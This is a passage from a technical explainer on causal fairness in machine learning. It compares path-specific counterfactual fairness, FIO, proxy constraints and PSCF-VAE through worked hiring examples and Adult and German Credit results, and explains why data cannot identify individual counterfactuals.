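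The loss can be large. Nabi and Shpitser tested FIO on the Adult dataset, which has records on 48,842 people and is used to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They counted the direct influence of sex and its influence through marital status as unfair. The unconstrained model had an accuracy of 82% and an unfair effect of 3.16, measured as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. Accuracy fell to 72% when they kept the effect between 0.95 and 1.05.

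Chiappa repeated the test to find out what caused the fall in accuracy. In her fit, the unconstrained effect was 3.64. When she required the effect to be below 3.7, a limit the unconstrained fit already met, FIO's accuracy fell to 73.8%. Requiring it to be below 1.05 reduced accuracy only slightly more, to 73.4%. Almost all of the loss therefore came from averaging over the mediators rather than from removing the unfair effect. Chiappa and Gillam describe an accuracy of about 74% on this dataset as that of a dummy classifier.

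### Keeping M and L under FIO's constraint

FIO's authors later found ways to avoid most of this loss. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, rewrite the regression for $Y$ so that the unfair effect appears as a single coefficient, $w_a$. For the hiring example, their formula becomes

$$C + M + 2L + 4A + w_a A.$$

Setting $w_a = -5$ gives the original equation, and setting $w_a = 0$ gives PSCF's formula, under which the woman scores 9. So in a linear model with the true coefficients, constraining the average effect can give the same predictions as correcting each person's prediction. In practice, fitting the model with $w_a$ fixed at zero may also change the other coefficients.

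In simulations by Nabi and colleagues, rewriting the regression alone was not enough, because that version still averaged over the mediators. The larger gains came from "hybrid" versions, which also include the distribution of the baseline features in the constrained fit and use everything known about each person. With only the direct path unfair, the mean squared error was 0.999 for an unconstrained model, 3.497 for the original FIO and 1.166 for the better hybrid. With two mediators and the same unfair paths as in the hiring example, the error fell from 2.484 to 1.131. Averaging was thus a feature of the original FIO, and Nabi and colleagues call it inefficient.

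### Cancelling M altogether

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from the mediator instead. They call a feature a proxy if $A$ influences it and we think it should not affect the decision. A score $R$ is free of proxy discrimination if intervening on the proxy $P$ makes no difference to the distribution of $R$:

$$P(R \mid do(P = p)) = P(R \mid do(P = p')).$$

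In the linear example, the other feature is $X = \alpha_X A + \beta P + N_X$, where $N_X$ is noise, and the score is $R = \lambda_P P + \lambda_X X$. Raising $P$ by one unit changes the score by $\lambda_P + \lambda_X\beta$. The change is zero if $\lambda_P = -\lambda_X\beta$, which leaves $R = \lambda_X(X - \beta P)$.

For the hiring example, $M$ is the proxy. The score gives $L$ a weight of 2, and $L$ contains half of $M$, so the weight on $M$ has to be $-1$. Chiappa's version of the constraint also sets the weight on $A$ to zero. The score becomes

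$$C - M + 2L = C + 2A + 2\epsilon_l,$$

which is $1 - 0 + 4 = 5$ for this woman. It is a coincidence that FIO gives her the same number. The negative weight doesn't penalise good ratings overall. It takes back exactly what the rating had contributed to the grade of the last post, so the manager's bias disappears from the score together with her own $\epsilon_m$.

Chiappa objects that this discards all the information in $M$. Whether that is a fault depends on what $M$ is. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) summarises the goal of the approach as a decision that proxies do not causally influence at all. If $M$ is marital status, an employer may well want this, because being married should not help anyone get a job, even when sex did not affect whether they married. PSCF would remove only the effect of sex on marital status and still use the remaining variation.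 If $M$ is a manager's rating, that remaining variation may well reflect real skill, in which case discarding it loses useful information.

Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a procedure that is closer to PSCF. When $A$ has an unfair influence $\alpha_X$ on a feature $X$ and the score may use $A$ directly, they give $A$ a weight of $-\lambda_X\alpha_X$. This cancels the influence and keeps the person's own $N_X$, much as the term $4A$ does in PSCF's formula. Chiappa's criticism therefore applies to their constraint on proxies but not to everything in their paper.

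### Four applicants compared

The table gives the scores of four applicants with $C = 1$. The first is the woman from the example.

| Applicant | $M$ | $L$ | $\epsilon_m$ | $\epsilon_l$ | Uncorrected | PSCF | FIO | Proxy constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Woman with a worse rating | −3 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Woman with a lower last post | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
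| Man | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

PSCF adds five points to each woman's score, which preserves the differences between them. FIO does not distinguish between the three women. The proxy constraint separates the woman with the lower last post from the others but does not account for differences that come from $\epsilon_m$.

Keeping individual information does not make PSCF the most accurate method that meets an average constraint. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, derive the predictor with the smallest mean squared error among all those whose average unfair effect is zero. It uses each person's own $M$ and $L$, and adjusts the ordinary prediction by an amount that depends on the person:

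$$\psi^*(z) = \psi_0(z) - \Theta\,\frac{D(z)}{\sigma^2(D)}.$$

Here $z$ is everything recorded about a person, $\psi_0$ is the ordinary prediction and $\Theta$ is the average unfair effect. $D(z)$ measures how strongly changing the prediction for people with record $z$ would alter that average, and $\sigma^2(D)$ is the variance of $D(z)$. The largest adjustments therefore go to the people for whom a small change does the most to meet the constraint. The adjustments average zero, so some people gain and others lose.

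In the hiring example, suppose half the applicants are women and the noise terms follow a standard normal distribution. The formula subtracts 1.3 points for every man. It adds only 0.3 points for the first woman in the table, but 2.2 for the woman with the lower last post. The mean squared error is only about 3.4 higher than for the ordinary prediction, compared with increases of 12.5 for PSCF and 20.5 for FIO.

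But the first woman now scores 4.3 and would have scored 7.7 if $A$ had been 0 along the unfair paths, so those paths still affect her score even though their average effect is zero. Nabi and Benkeser criticise the simple remedy of predicting for everybody as if they had the baseline value, because it shifts the overall average and causes large errors in the other group. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to predict the historical scores, but PSCF produces those errors by design, because the historical scores are five points too low for every woman.

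### Where linearity and additive noise come in

Judea Pearl (2007), in *Counterfactuals in linear systems*, states the general result behind this arithmetic. In a linear causal model, data can determine the expected value of any counterfactual, whatever evidence we have about the person. With two-valued variables, even experimental data may not be enough to determine it. The result assumes the model is linear, as PSCF does at several points.

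Fitting the model is the first step that relies on linearity. A regression of $M$ on $A$ and $C$ recovers the true coefficients if the equation is linear and the noise is independent of $A$ and $C$. If the equation has another form, the estimated noise terms include whatever the regression misses, so they may still depend on $A$. The calculation does not require the noise to be Gaussian, although Chiappa assumes that it is.

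Linearity also makes the correction the same for everyone. Suppose the manager's bias grew with the test result, so that $M = -2AC + C + \epsilon_m$. We could still solve for $\epsilon_m$ and recompute $M$, but the correction would add two points to the rating of a woman with $C = 1$ and six to that of a woman with $C = 3$. The correction also varies if $Y$ contains an extra term $M^2$, even when both ratings rise by two points. Raising the first woman's rating from 0 to 2 adds four further points to her score, while raising the second woman's from $-3$ to $-1$ lowers hers by eight. In such models the three steps still work, but subtracting one average effect from everybody's prediction does not. FIO's shortcut of inserting the average $M$ and $L$ into the equation for $Y$ also fails with $M^2$, because the average of a square is not the square of the average.

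We computed the unfair effect of $-5$ with $A = 0$ along the fair path, but the correction for a woman leaves $A$ at 1 there. The unfair effect is the same for both values only because the model is linear.

Abduction relied on additive noise here, because we found $\epsilon_m$ by subtracting the rest of the equation from the observed rating, and then added the same amount back with $A = 0$. This works for any equation in which the noise is added to a function of the direct causes, even if that function is nonlinear. But suppose that women's ratings also varied twice as much as men's, so that $M = -2A + C + (1 + A)\epsilon_m$. The first woman's $\epsilon_m$ would then be 0.5, her corrected rating 1.5 and her score 8, whereas a firm that assumed additive noise would give her a score of 9.

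## How does PSCF-VAE handle nonlinear data, and what did its tests show?

Linear PSCF finds a person's noise term by subtraction. This is impossible when the feature is a category, such as marital status, and it gives the wrong answer when the assumed equation is wrong. Chiappa therefore proposed PSCF-VAE, which replaces the linear equations with neural networks and uses another network to estimate what is particular to each person. She adapted it from the variational autoencoder (VAE), a general-purpose model of data.

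### Variational autoencoders

A VAE treats each record $x$ as generated from a few hidden numbers $z$, its latent variables. In records of job applicants, these might come to reflect something like ability or health, but nobody labels them. The model first draws $z$ from a simple fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a bell curve, and then draws the record from a distribution $p(x \mid z)$, which a neural network called the decoder computes from $z$. For a continuous feature, this distribution can be a bell curve whose mean the network computes, and for a categorical feature it is a probability for each category. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) points out that the overall distribution of records can be very complex even though each step is simple, because it mixes the distributions produced by every value of $z$.

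Training should make the actual records as probable as possible. But the probability of a record is an average over every possible $z$,

$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

which is generally too hard to compute when the decoder is a neural network. The reverse question, which values of $z$ probably produced this $x$, is just as hard. A VAE answers it approximately with a second network, the encoder, which reads $x$ and outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve $q(z \mid x)$. The two networks train together to raise a quantity that can never exceed the true log-probability, the evidence lower bound:

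$$\log p(x) \geq E_q[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the record from the encoder's $z$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another, so the second term keeps the encoder's distributions close to $p(z)$. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the encoder's error, also measured by KL divergence.

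Training adjusts the networks' weights in small steps, so we need to know how the bound changes with each weight even though $z$ is random. The usual method is to draw $e$ from a standard normal distribution and set $z = \mu + \sigma e$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the encoder's outputs. The randomness then comes only from $e$, which does not depend on the weights.

### The algorithm

For the causal graph of the linear example, PSCF-VAE adds one latent variable for each feature that needs correcting, $H_m$ for $M$ and $H_l$ for $L$. The structural equations become

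$$M \sim p(M \mid A, C, H_m), \quad L \sim p(L \mid A, C, M, H_l), \quad Y \sim p(Y \mid A, C, M, L),$$

where each $p$ is a decoder with 100 hidden units. In Chiappa's experiments each latent variable consists of ten numbers. The encoder reads $A$, $C$, $M$ and $L$, but not $Y$, because nobody has yet made a decision about a new applicant.

Take a woman ($A = 1$), with men as the baseline. The three steps of a counterfactual now look like this:

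1. Abduction: draw $h_m$ and $h_l$ from the curves that the encoder gives for her features.
2. Action: set $A$ to 0 in the decoders for $M$ and $Y$, and leave it at 1 in the decoder for $L$.
3. Prediction: draw a corrected $M$, then a corrected $L$ that depends on it, and compute the expected $Y$ from both.

Chiappa repeats this 500 times for each person and averages the results. All the networks are trained at once, so the latent variables and the predictor of $Y$ are learned together. Kusner and colleagues instead inferred the latent variables first and then fitted a separate predictor.

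### Keeping the latent variables independent of A

In the causal model, a person's noise terms do not depend on $A$. PSCF-VAE draws $H_m$ from the same distribution for women and men, but this does not guarantee that the encoder's estimates have the same distribution in both groups. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues noted in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) that information about the sensitive attribute can leak into the latent variables, particularly when the attribute is correlated with the outcome. As in the linear case, any influence of $A$ that the fitted equations miss can also end up in the estimated noise, here $H_m$, and setting $A$ to 0 in the decoder would not remove it.

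Chiappa's remedy, taken from Louizos and colleagues, is to subtract a penalty from the training objective. The penalty is $\beta$ times the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of values through a similarity score $k(h, h') = e^{-\gamma |h - h'|^2}$. The score is 1 for identical values and close to 0 for distant ones. If $W$ is the set of latent values for women, $V$ the set for men, and $\bar{k}$ the average score over all pairs, then

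$$\mathrm{MMD} = \bar{k}(W, W) + \bar{k}(V, V) - 2\,\bar{k}(W, V).$$

When the two groups have the same values, the terms cancel. If every woman has the value 0, while half the men have $-1$ and half have $1$, the averages are equal, but with $\gamma = 1$ the MMD is $1 + 0.51 - 2 \times 0.37 = 0.77$. With enough data, the MMD is zero only if the whole distributions match. The weight $\beta$ sets the trade-off between matching the distributions and modelling the data accurately, and Chiappa notes that different values of $\beta$ may correspond to different levels of fairness.

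She also tried removing the dependence with an adversary, but found the MMD more stable. *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (2020) confirms that some such step is necessary, since several earlier VAE methods left too much dependence on $A$ under the plain objective. The MMD penalty is still used, for example to train a VAE in the robustness experiments of *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. However, matching the two groups does not determine which man's latent value corresponds to which woman's.

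### The noise that PSCF-VAE draws afresh

The latent variable $H_m$ explains only part of why a person's $M$ differs from the average. For a continuous feature, the decoder outputs a normal distribution and the algorithm draws $M$ from it, which adds a second noise term, $\eta_m$. Chiappa writes the full noise as $\epsilon_m = H_m + \eta_m$. PSCF-VAE infers $H_m$ from the person's features but draws a new $\eta_m$ each time.

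This changes the score of the woman from the linear example, who had $C = 1$, $M = 0$ and $L = 2$, with $\epsilon_m = 1$ and $\epsilon_l = 1$. Suppose PSCF-VAE has learned the true equations, and that half the variance of each noise term belongs to $H$ and half to $\eta$, both normally distributed. Given only that $H_m + \eta_m = 1$, the best estimate of $H_m$ is 0.5, and the same holds for $H_l$. The fresh $\eta$ values average zero, so on average her corrected rating is $0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, her corrected grade is $1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.25$, and her score is $1 + 1.5 + 4.5 = 7$, compared with 9 under linear PSCF and 5 under FIO.

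She ends up halfway because half of her individual variation is lost. Taking 500 draws stabilizes the answer but doesn't recover her own $\eta$. For the same reason, a woman with the same test result and noise terms of $-1$ scores 3 rather than 1. This example has to assume the share of one half, because linear records like these determine the total variance of each noise term but not how it divides.

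The same loss appears when we impose her actual sex on every path. Her features should come back unchanged, but her average rating comes out at $-0.5$ instead of 0, and her score at 2 instead of 4. This violates the requirement that setting a variable to the value it already has must leave everything else unchanged. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) call this requirement composition in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*. They also state that a VAE's latent variable is not the same as a causal model's noise term.

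With a categorical feature, the decoder's probabilities play the role of $\eta$. Suppose the decoder, given a married woman's $h_m$ and female sex, assigns a 60% probability to being married. Imposing her actual sex would then make her unmarried in about 200 of the 500 draws.

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, showed how to avoid this. They infer both parts of the noise and reuse both. When the decoder's spread is constant, the corrected feature is simply

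$$M + \big[\mu(h_m, A = 0) - \mu(h_m, A = 1)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the decoder's mean. For this woman it gives $0 + 2 = 2$, the same as linear PSCF, whatever value of $h_m$ the encoder proposes. But Chiappa discarded $\eta_m$ for a reason. The penalty pushes whatever still depends on $A$ out of $H_m$, and some of it may land in $\eta_m$. Reusing $\eta_m$ would put that part back into the corrected feature.

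This weakens the method's claim to individual fairness. Chiappa's definition requires the result computed with this woman's own noise terms, which is 9 in the example. PSCF-VAE instead gives her the average for people who share her latent values. The errors in this example cancel over all women, so the correction is right on average, though wrong for most of them. One defense is to treat $\eta$ as temporary luck that need not carry over to the counterfactual, but that is a further assumption about the feature, and it is doubtful for marital status.

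The result also depends on whether men go through the same procedure. If they keep their ordinary predictions, as in linear PSCF, a man with this woman's noise terms and test result still scores 7. That equals her corrected score, although the fair path should put her two points ahead. If his features also pass through the latent variables, he scores 5, which restores the two-point gap. Chiappa passed men's features through the latent variables in both of her tests.

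### The Adult test

Chiappa tested PSCF-VAE on the Adult dataset, the 1994 US census records that Nabi and Shpitser had used for FIO. She took 32,561 people for training and 16,281 for testing, and assumed the same causal graph as Nabi and Shpitser:

| Variable | Content |
|---|---|
| $A$ | sex, with men as the baseline |
| $C$ | age and nationality |
| $M$ | marital status |
| $L$ | level of education |
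| $R$ | working class, occupation and hours per week |
| $Y$ | income above or below 50,000 dollars |

Marital status influences education, and both influence $R$. As in the FIO test, the direct path and every path through marital status are unfair. Sex's influence on education or work by other routes is fair. To correct a woman's record, PSCF-VAE draws a marital status as if she were a man. It then draws her education and work as those of a woman with that marital status, and predicts her income as if she were a man.

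| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 82.7% |
| PSCF-VAE, $\beta = 0$ | 81.2% |
| PSCF-VAE, $\beta = 5{,}000$ | about 78% |
| PSCF-VAE, $\beta = 10{,}000$ | 73.4% |
| FIO | 73.4 to 73.8% |

Chiappa considered PSCF-VAE fair at 78% accuracy because the latent variables had similar distributions for women and men at that setting. By her figures, PSCF-VAE was therefore about four percentage points more accurate than FIO.

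According to the dataset's documentation, the *uci census codebook*, 76.07% of the people earn 50,000 dollars or less, so always predicting "below" would be more accurate than both FIO and PSCF-VAE at the highest $\beta$. At 78% accuracy, PSCF-VAE keeps less than a third of the uncorrected model's advantage over that rule. This form of FIO was also a weak baseline. In a later test on the same graph, Chikahara and colleagues obtained 81.2% accuracy for FIO with a neural network and 73.4% for PSCF.

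The loss of accuracy may not have been necessary for fairness. The preprint by Chiappa and Gillam reports an earlier version, with two-dimensional latent variables and a penalty that began after 5,000 training steps. By step 8,000, the MMD for marital status had fallen from 611 to 6.7 (in ten-thousandths), while accuracy had fallen only from 81.7% to 80.2%. Between steps 15,000 and 20,000, accuracy dropped from 79.4% to 74.0%, but the MMD for marital status rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2, so the later drop in accuracy came with no measurable gain in independence for that variable. During training, the latent distributions lost several of their separate peaks, which removed information about individuals. Chiappa and Gillam could not tell whether this simplification was necessary to make the groups match or a drawback of the MMD.

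Another test isolated the loss of accuracy from passing data through latent variables. The researchers added direct discrimination against women to the Berkeley admissions data, then used the method to remove it. Department choice needed no correction, but they passed it through a latent variable anyway. Accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 67.9% for a prediction from department alone. The average loss was small in this case, but it doesn't show how many applicants' departments changed in the reconstruction.

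Adult is a questionable test of fairness. Its labels record what people earned, so they include the unfair influences that PSCF removes, and the prediction task doesn't involve a decision about anyone. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) calls the task contrived. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports that 50,000 dollars was at the 89th percentile of women's incomes, so the great majority of women in the data fall below the threshold and a model can easily be accurate about them.

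### The German Credit test

The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 people with loans, and the task is to classify each person as a good or bad risk. In Chiappa's graph, $A$ is sex and $C$ is age. $S$ combines the status of the checking account, savings and housing, and $R$ combines the amount and duration of the loan. The unfair paths are $A \to Y$ and $A \to S \to Y$, so only $S$ needs a latent variable.

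Accuracy on the 300 test cases was 76.0% for every $\beta$ from 0 to 10,000, the same as without correction. The latent variables hardly differed between women and men even without a penalty. Chiappa and Gillam reported a similar pattern in the preprint and concluded that a mismatch between model and data was not a problem here.

A simpler possible explanation is that the dataset does not record sex. It has one variable that combines sex and marital status, and the documentation that researchers relied on was wrong about its codes. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version posted after Chiappa's paper, states that single men and women who are not single share a code, so sex cannot be recovered. If the groups labelled "women" and "men" were both mixtures of the sexes, we would expect them to look alike. The unchanged accuracy of 76.0% is therefore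 not good evidence that PSCF-VAE removes the influence of sex without reducing accuracy. It is also only six points higher than the accuracy of calling everyone a good risk, since 700 of the 1,000 loans were good.

### Judging fairness from histograms

Neither dataset contains anyone's true counterfactual, so Chiappa could not check whether the corrected marital statuses and predictions were right. She judged fairness by whether histograms of the latent variables for women and men overlapped. For Adult, she showed two dimensions of the latent variable for marital status and one for education, the only dimensions with a visible difference.

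Overlapping histograms are evidence that the latent variables carry little information about sex, which is the purpose of the penalty, but not that they preserve other information about individuals. If the encoder gave everyone the same bell curve, the histograms would overlap perfectly, but the corrected features would contain no information about a person beyond $A$ and $C$.

Composition would have been a useful second check because it requires no counterfactual data. One can set each person's sex to its actual value and count how many get their own marital status back. Monteiro and colleagues add effectiveness, which tests whether the altered features look like those of the imposed group, and reversibility, which tests whether changing $A$ and then changing it back restores the original. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) still relies on these three checks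 when the true counterfactuals are unavailable. A model that passed all three would behave like some causal model, though not necessarily the one that produced the data.

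## Why can data not settle what would have happened to one person?

Two causal models can fit every record and every experiment equally well and still give opposite answers about what would have happened to each person. For example, let $A$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let $M$ be 1 if an applicant's former manager recommended them and 0 if not. The noise term $U$ is 1 for half the people of each sex and 0 for the other half.

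- Model 1: $M = U$.
- Model 2: $M = U$ if $A = 0$, and $M = 1 - U$ if $A = 1$.

Sex makes no difference to anyone's recommendation in Model 1, but it makes a difference to everyone's in Model 2, where half the applicants would get a recommendation only if they were men and the other half only if they were women.

Both models produce the same records, in which half the men and half the women have a recommendation. If an experimenter could assign $A$ at random, half of each group would again have $M = 1$, because $U$ and $1 - U$ are both fair coins. The only other experiments set $M$ itself, and then $M$ is whatever the experimenter chose. Every possible experiment therefore has the same result under both models.

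A woman with a recommendation has $U = 1$ under Model 1, so she would also have had a recommendation as a man. Under Model 2 she has $U = 0$, so as a man she would not have had one. If the firm interviews exactly the people with recommendations, and the path $A \to M \to \hat{Y}$ is unfair, then PIU is 0 under Model 1 and 1 under Model 2.

Better fitting does not help because, as Wu and colleagues point out, statistical methods such as maximum likelihood cannot distinguish models that imply the same distribution of the data. The checks on PSCF-VAE from the previous section cannot distinguish the two models either. $U$ has the same distribution for women and men in both models, so the histograms would overlap perfectly, and both satisfy composition, effectiveness and reversibility.

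One might suspect that the example works only because $A$ and $M$ are uncorrelated. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, gave a pair of models without this feature. Here they are as Models 3 and 4, with three equally common kinds of people and $M_0$ and $M_1$ for a person's recommendation as a man and as a woman:

| Share of people | Model 3: $M_0$, $M_1$ | Model 4: $M_0$, $M_1$ |
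|---|---|---|
| One third | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| One third | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| One third | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both models, two thirds of men and one third of women have a recommendation. But changing a person's sex would change whether they have one for everyone in Model 3, and for only a third of people in Model 4.

### One value per person

The data do not determine the joint distribution of $M_0$ and $M_1$, that is, how often each pair of values occurs in the same person. Records and experiments determine only how common each value is among men and among women.

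For the fair coin, let $q$ be the share of people who would have a recommendation whether they were a man or a woman. Half of all people would have one if they were men, so a share of $\tfrac{1}{2} - q$ would have one only if they were men. The same share would have one only if they were women, so PIU is $1 - 2q$. The data fit any $q$ from 0, as in Model 2, to $\tfrac{1}{2}$, as in Model 1.

Nobody sees both values for the same person, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Wang and colleagues state that, as a result, even randomised experiments cannot recover the dependence between the two values. A larger sample gives more precise estimates for each group, and randomisation makes the groups comparable, but researchers still observe only one value for each person.

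Data could settle what would have happened to one person if researchers could observe that person under both conditions. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes doing this with a crossover trial without carryover effects. Researchers observe someone under one condition, return everything to its earlier state, and then observe the same person under the other. Such trials are rarely possible even in medicine, and nobody can repeat a person's career with a different sex.

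Recording more about each person sometimes helps. Suppose half the managers recommend only men and the other half only women. Then Model 2 is true, and the firm could learn this by recording who each applicant's manager was. But if every manager recommends half the men and half the women, the same question remains for each manager.

The gap matters for PSCF because PSCF corrects mediators. If only the direct path is unfair, a firm can run its own decision rule on the same application with each value of $A$ and see both decisions. Chikahara and colleagues note that in this case the firm can remove the unfairness by leaving $A$ out of the inputs.

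### Hidden causes, recanting witnesses and a person's own features

A quantity is identified if the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. Wu and colleagues list three reasons why a fairness measure may not be identified and illustrate each with a small graph. An average unfair effect avoids only one of these problems.

#### Unmeasured common causes

The smallest graph has an arrow $A \to Y$ and a hidden variable with arrows into both $A$ and $Y$. An association between $A$ and $Y$ could come from that first arrow or from the hidden variable. Randomising $A$ removes the second source, because the hidden variable no longer influences $A$.

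Randomizing the treatment does not solve the problem of a hidden variable that influences both a mediator and the outcome. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) discusses a trial that randomly invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. The trial could show whether the invitation reduced depression. But to find out how much of the effect came from getting a job, the researchers also had to adjust for how depressed people were beforehand, since that probably influenced both their chances of finding work and their later mental health.

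Controlling for the mediator can create an association where there is no effect. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) compares this to a hallway light with a switch at each end. Alice sees the light come on, knows she didn't touch her switch, and concludes that Uma flipped the other one. In the same way, if women need more skill than men to get a recommendation, then sex predicts skill among people with recommendations. A regression of past hiring decisions on sex and recommendations may then show an effect of sex even if the firm ignored sex.

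If a classifier makes the decision using only recorded features, hidden variables cannot influence the decision directly, but they can still link those features.

#### The recanting witness

The smallest graph here has $A \to R$ and then two routes from $R$ to the decision, $R \to V \to \hat{Y}$ and $R \to \hat{Y}$, one fair and the other unfair. In the earlier admissions example, $R$ would be a student's educational opportunities and $V$ coaching for the test. If we change $A$ from 0 to 1 only along the route through coaching, $V$ must be computed from $R_1$ while the direct route to the decision uses $R_0$. Avin and colleagues named $R$ the recanting witness because it resembles a witness who changes their story.

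Even the average effect now depends on the missing joint distribution of $R_0$ and $R_1$. Avin and colleagues show this with numbers. Let $R_0$ and $R_1$ have the same distributions as $M_0$ and $M_1$ in Models 3 and 4. Suppose that exactly the students with good opportunities get coaching, and that the college admits everyone who has either, plus half of the rest by lottery. With $A = 0$ everywhere, it admits five sixths of students under both models. Changing $A$ to 1 along the coaching route raises the admission rate to 1 under Model 3, because every student has $R_0 = 1$ or $R_1 = 1$. Under Model 4, a third of students have neither, so the rate stays at five sixths. The average effect along this route is $\tfrac{1}{6}$ in one model and 0 in the other, and no experiment can show which model is right.

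The workshop trial has a recanting witness too. The workshops may have raised people's confidence, which could help them find work and also improve their mental health directly. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that the effect on mental health through employment then depends on the joint distribution of a person's confidence with and without the workshop. Measuring confidence doesn't reveal this joint distribution, because each person was either invited or not.

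A variable can lie on both a fair and an unfair route without being a recanting witness. In the linear hiring example, the grade of the last post, $L$, is on the fair route $A \to L \to Y$ and the unfair route $A \to M \to L \to Y$. These routes merge at $L$, which passes a single value on to $Y$. A recanting witness arises only when the routes share a variable and then separate. Avin and colleagues proved that, if there are no hidden common causes, experiments identify the average effect exactly when there is no recanting witness. When there is none, one can always describe the chosen paths by their first arrow out of $A$, as in Chiappa's graphs for the hiring example and the Adult dataset.

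#### Conditioning on the person's own features

For this obstacle, $A \to M \to \hat{Y}$ is enough. To see why, we can draw the actual and imagined worlds side by side, with a prime for the imagined one:

$$A \to M \leftarrow U \to M' \leftarrow A'.$$

Wu and colleagues call this kind of graph a w graph, after its zigzag shape. A woman's observed $M$ is evidence about $U$, which also determines her $M'$. We need the distribution of $M_0$ among women with her value of $M_1$. That comes from the joint distribution of $M_0$ and $M_1$, which differs between Models 1 and 2.

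Conditioning on age doesn't cause the problem, because $A$ doesn't influence age. The average unfair effect among thirty-year-old women is therefore no harder to identify than the average among all women. The problem arises when we restrict the average to thirty-year-old women with a recommendation, because $A$ can influence whether someone has one.

An average over the whole population does not condition on $M$, so it avoids this third obstacle. It still requires measurements of the relevant common causes and a graph without recanting witnesses.

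### Deriving the average effect

Take the graph with one mediator, $A \to M \to \hat{Y}$ and $A \to \hat{Y}$. We want the average of $\hat{Y}_1(M_0)$, the decision when $A$ is 1 on the direct path and $M$ has the value it would have had with $A = 0$. Let $\hat{Y}_1(m)$ be the decision when $A$ is 1 and $M$ is fixed at the number $m$. Sorting people by their value of $M_0$ gives

$$E[\hat{Y}_1(M_0)] = \sum_m E[\hat{Y}_1(m) \mid M_0 = m]\, P(M_0 = m).$$

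The first factor combines two worlds, since it concerns decisions with $A = 1$ among people sorted by their $M$ with $A = 0$. If $\hat{Y}_1(m)$ is independent of $M_0$, we can drop the condition:

$$E[\hat{Y}_1(M_0)] = \sum_m E[\hat{Y}_1(m)]\, P(M_0 = m).$$

Each factor now concerns one world only. Without unmeasured common causes, people who actually have $A = 1$ and $M = m$ show what the decision would be if everyone had those values, and people with $A = 0$ show the distribution of $M_0$. This gives

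$$E[\hat{Y}_1(M_0)] = \sum_m E[\hat{Y} \mid A = 1, M = m]\, P(M = m \mid A = 0).$$

Everything on the right is available from records. Subtracting the average decision with $A = 0$ everywhere gives the average effect along the direct path:

$$\sum_m \big(E[\hat{Y} \mid A = 1, m] - E[\hat{Y} \mid A = 0, m]\big)\, P(m \mid A = 0).$$

If the path through $M$ is the unfair one, the same steps give

$$\sum_m E[\hat{Y} \mid A = 0, m]\,\big(P(m \mid A = 1) - P(m \mid A = 0)\big).$$

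The derivation uses five assumptions, which Andrews and Didelez set out separately:

- Consistency: a person who actually has $A = a$ has $M = M_a$, and likewise for the decision.
- Positivity: every value of $M$ that occurs in one group also occurs in the other.
- Nothing unmeasured influences both $A$ and the mediator, or both $A$ and the decision. Randomising $A$ guarantees this.
- Within each group, nothing unmeasured influences both $M$ and the decision. Randomising $M$ as well would guarantee this.
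- Cross-world independence: $\hat{Y}_a(m)$ is independent of $M_{a'}$, even when $a$ and $a'$ differ.

If the data include some common causes, one applies the formula separately to each group of people with the same values of those causes, then averages the results. Steen and Vansteelandt stress that $A$ must not influence any of those common causes.

For the firm that interviews exactly the people with recommendations, the second formula gives an unfair effect of 0 under both Models 1 and 2, and $\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$ under both Models 3 and 4. But PIU is 0 under Model 1 and 1 under Model 2, and it is 1 under Model 3 and $\tfrac{1}{3}$ under Model 4.

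The formula requires no structural equations, so people can apply it to complicated data. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) used a version with two mediators to study pulse oximeters, which tend to overestimate blood oxygen in patients with dark skin. They used two large hospital datasets to estimate how much these errors changed the treatment of Black patients. They found a minimal effect on how often patients received invasive ventilation and a more pronounced effect on its duration. They note that the effect would not be identified if the two mediators were linked in ways other than those they assumed.

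The results can depend heavily on the causal graph. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, applied the formulas to a revised version of the Adult dataset. Women in it were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. When the graph had education as a common cause and working hours as a mediator, the direct effect of sex accounted for about 16 of those points. They then added occupation as a mediator, and family relationship and native country as common causes. In this second analysis, the gap was 17.4 points and the total effect of sex was 0.5 points.

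That second result is doubtful. The relationship variable records, among other things, whether someone is a husband or a wife, so positivity fails almost by definition. Sex may also influence marital status, which Chiappa treated in the same data as a mediator on an unfair path.

### The assumption that no experiment can test

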